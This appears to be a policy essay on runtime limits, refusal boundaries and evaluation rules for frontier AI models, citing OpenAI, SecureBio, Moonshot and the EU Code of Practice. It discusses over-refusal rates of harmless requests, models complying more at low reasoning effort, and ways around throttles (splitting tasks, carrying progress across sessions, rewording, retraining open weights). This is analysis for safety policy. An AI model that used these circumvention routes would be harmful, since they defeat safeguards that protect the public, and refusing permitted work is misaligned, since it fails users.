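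This is closer to a selective throttle than an effort setting is, because it weakens only one kind of work. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to notice the limit and look for a way around it. But an honest researcher whom the system flags by mistake also gets poor answers and has no reason to distrust them.

OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for individual accounts that seem risky. Astra then refuses most security requests that could serve either attack or defence. Like a throttle, the boundary is a runtime setting on a finished model, but it lowers C, the rate at which the model helps, without reducing the model's ability.

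SecureBio's tests show how well safeguards of this kind can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Dividing the share of harmful requests it blocked by the share of harmless ones it blocked gives about 18 (82.9 ÷ 4.7). This is a fair standard for a throttle to meet, though it differs slightly from the selectivity ratio, which leaves refusals aside. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is higher, at about 66, because it blocked just 1% of the harmless requests, but it also blocked only 66.2% of the harmful ones, so comparing the models by this ratio alone would favour the one that let more dangerous requests through.

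The Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove the hacking ability itself by leaving material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The new score was still far above its predecessor's 33%. General programming skill probably makes up for much of the missing material.

Users cannot undo this removal by changing a setting, which is an advantage over any throttle, especially for a model with public weights like this one. However, someone with the weights could still train the model on the missing material.

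### Sending a conversation to more reasoning

OpenAI has also done the opposite and given sensitive conversations more computation. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send some of them, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It said it chose reasoning models because they apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. OpenAI gives much the same explanation in its GPT-5.4 card.

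OpenAI's claim that longer reasoning helps models refuse harmful requests doesn't hold for every model. Longer reasoning made several other companies' models more likely to comply with such requests. OpenAI has better grounds for the claim about its own models, because it trains them to reason about its written policies.

Sending a distressed user to a stronger model and a would-be hacker to a weaker one is consistent, because the risks differ. A good answer helps the hacker do harm, whereas the distressed user may be harmed if the model misses a warning sign or gives careless advice. A company that reduced computation for every sensitive conversation would protect against misuse but increase the risk to distressed users.

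### Why evaluators test at full strength

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles its models' most dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version tells evaluators to approximate the most an attacker could get out of a model by using its most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a variant that hardly ever refuses.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) takes a similar approach. Companies can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. Signatories must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, such as adjusting inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. Their evaluators must draw out at least as much capability as realistic attackers could. The Code also lists inference compute as a possible trigger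 for further evaluation.

The main argument for these rules is that a setting is much easier to change than a model. A customer can raise the effort level, someone who steals the weights can ignore it, and the company may later raise the default to match a competitor. If the company had tested only the old default, nobody would know what capabilities the new one had made available.

Testing a model at full strength is the right way to measure its ability, but can give misleading results about refusals. GPT-oss-120b gave far more harmful answers at low reasoning effort than at high. A developer who tested it only at high effort would get a good estimate of Q, the usefulness of its help, but a much too optimistic estimate of C.

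A cautious developer can multiply the highest C found at any setting by the highest Q found at any setting. With the invented figures at the start, this gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, twice the expected harm at the worst single setting. A developer that finds this estimate too pessimistic can measure both quantities at every setting it sells.

### When a limit could count as a safeguard

A company can test a model at full strength and still get credit later for limiting it. OpenAI first rates a model's abilities, then decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release. For GPT-6 Astra, an internal report on the safeguards went to an advisory group and then to the company's leaders. OpenAI could consider a throttle when it assesses safeguards, along with classifiers and access rules.

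Throttles could also count as safety measures under the EU Code, which requires such measures to hold up under adversarial pressure. The Code's open-ended list of examples includes filtered training data, refusal training, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and staged access, but not throttles.

The case for crediting runtime limits in a risk assessment is that outsiders who can't lift them can use only the weaker model, so an estimate based on the full model overstates what those people can do. AISI's simulated break-in needed 30 million tokens. A limit would protect against that attack if the company's servers held every customer well below that number and the company could stop people from using several accounts. If classifiers get credit even though a clever prompt can fool them, it would be odd to give none to a token limit, which a prompt can't change.

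The credit should cover only the threats the limit blocks. A company could claim it against outside customers planning long attacks, but not against thieves, employees with access to the full model, or anyone who needs only a short answer. Before claiming it, the company should have testers attack the throttled system by splitting up tasks, saving progress between sessions and rewording requests. It should also check that the limit hasn't weakened refusals or left its monitors too little to read.

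Raising the limit afterwards would amount to releasing a more capable model, so it should require the same tests. Replacing the model while keeping the same limit should also require these tests, because newer models often do more with fewer tokens, as OpenAI advertises in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.
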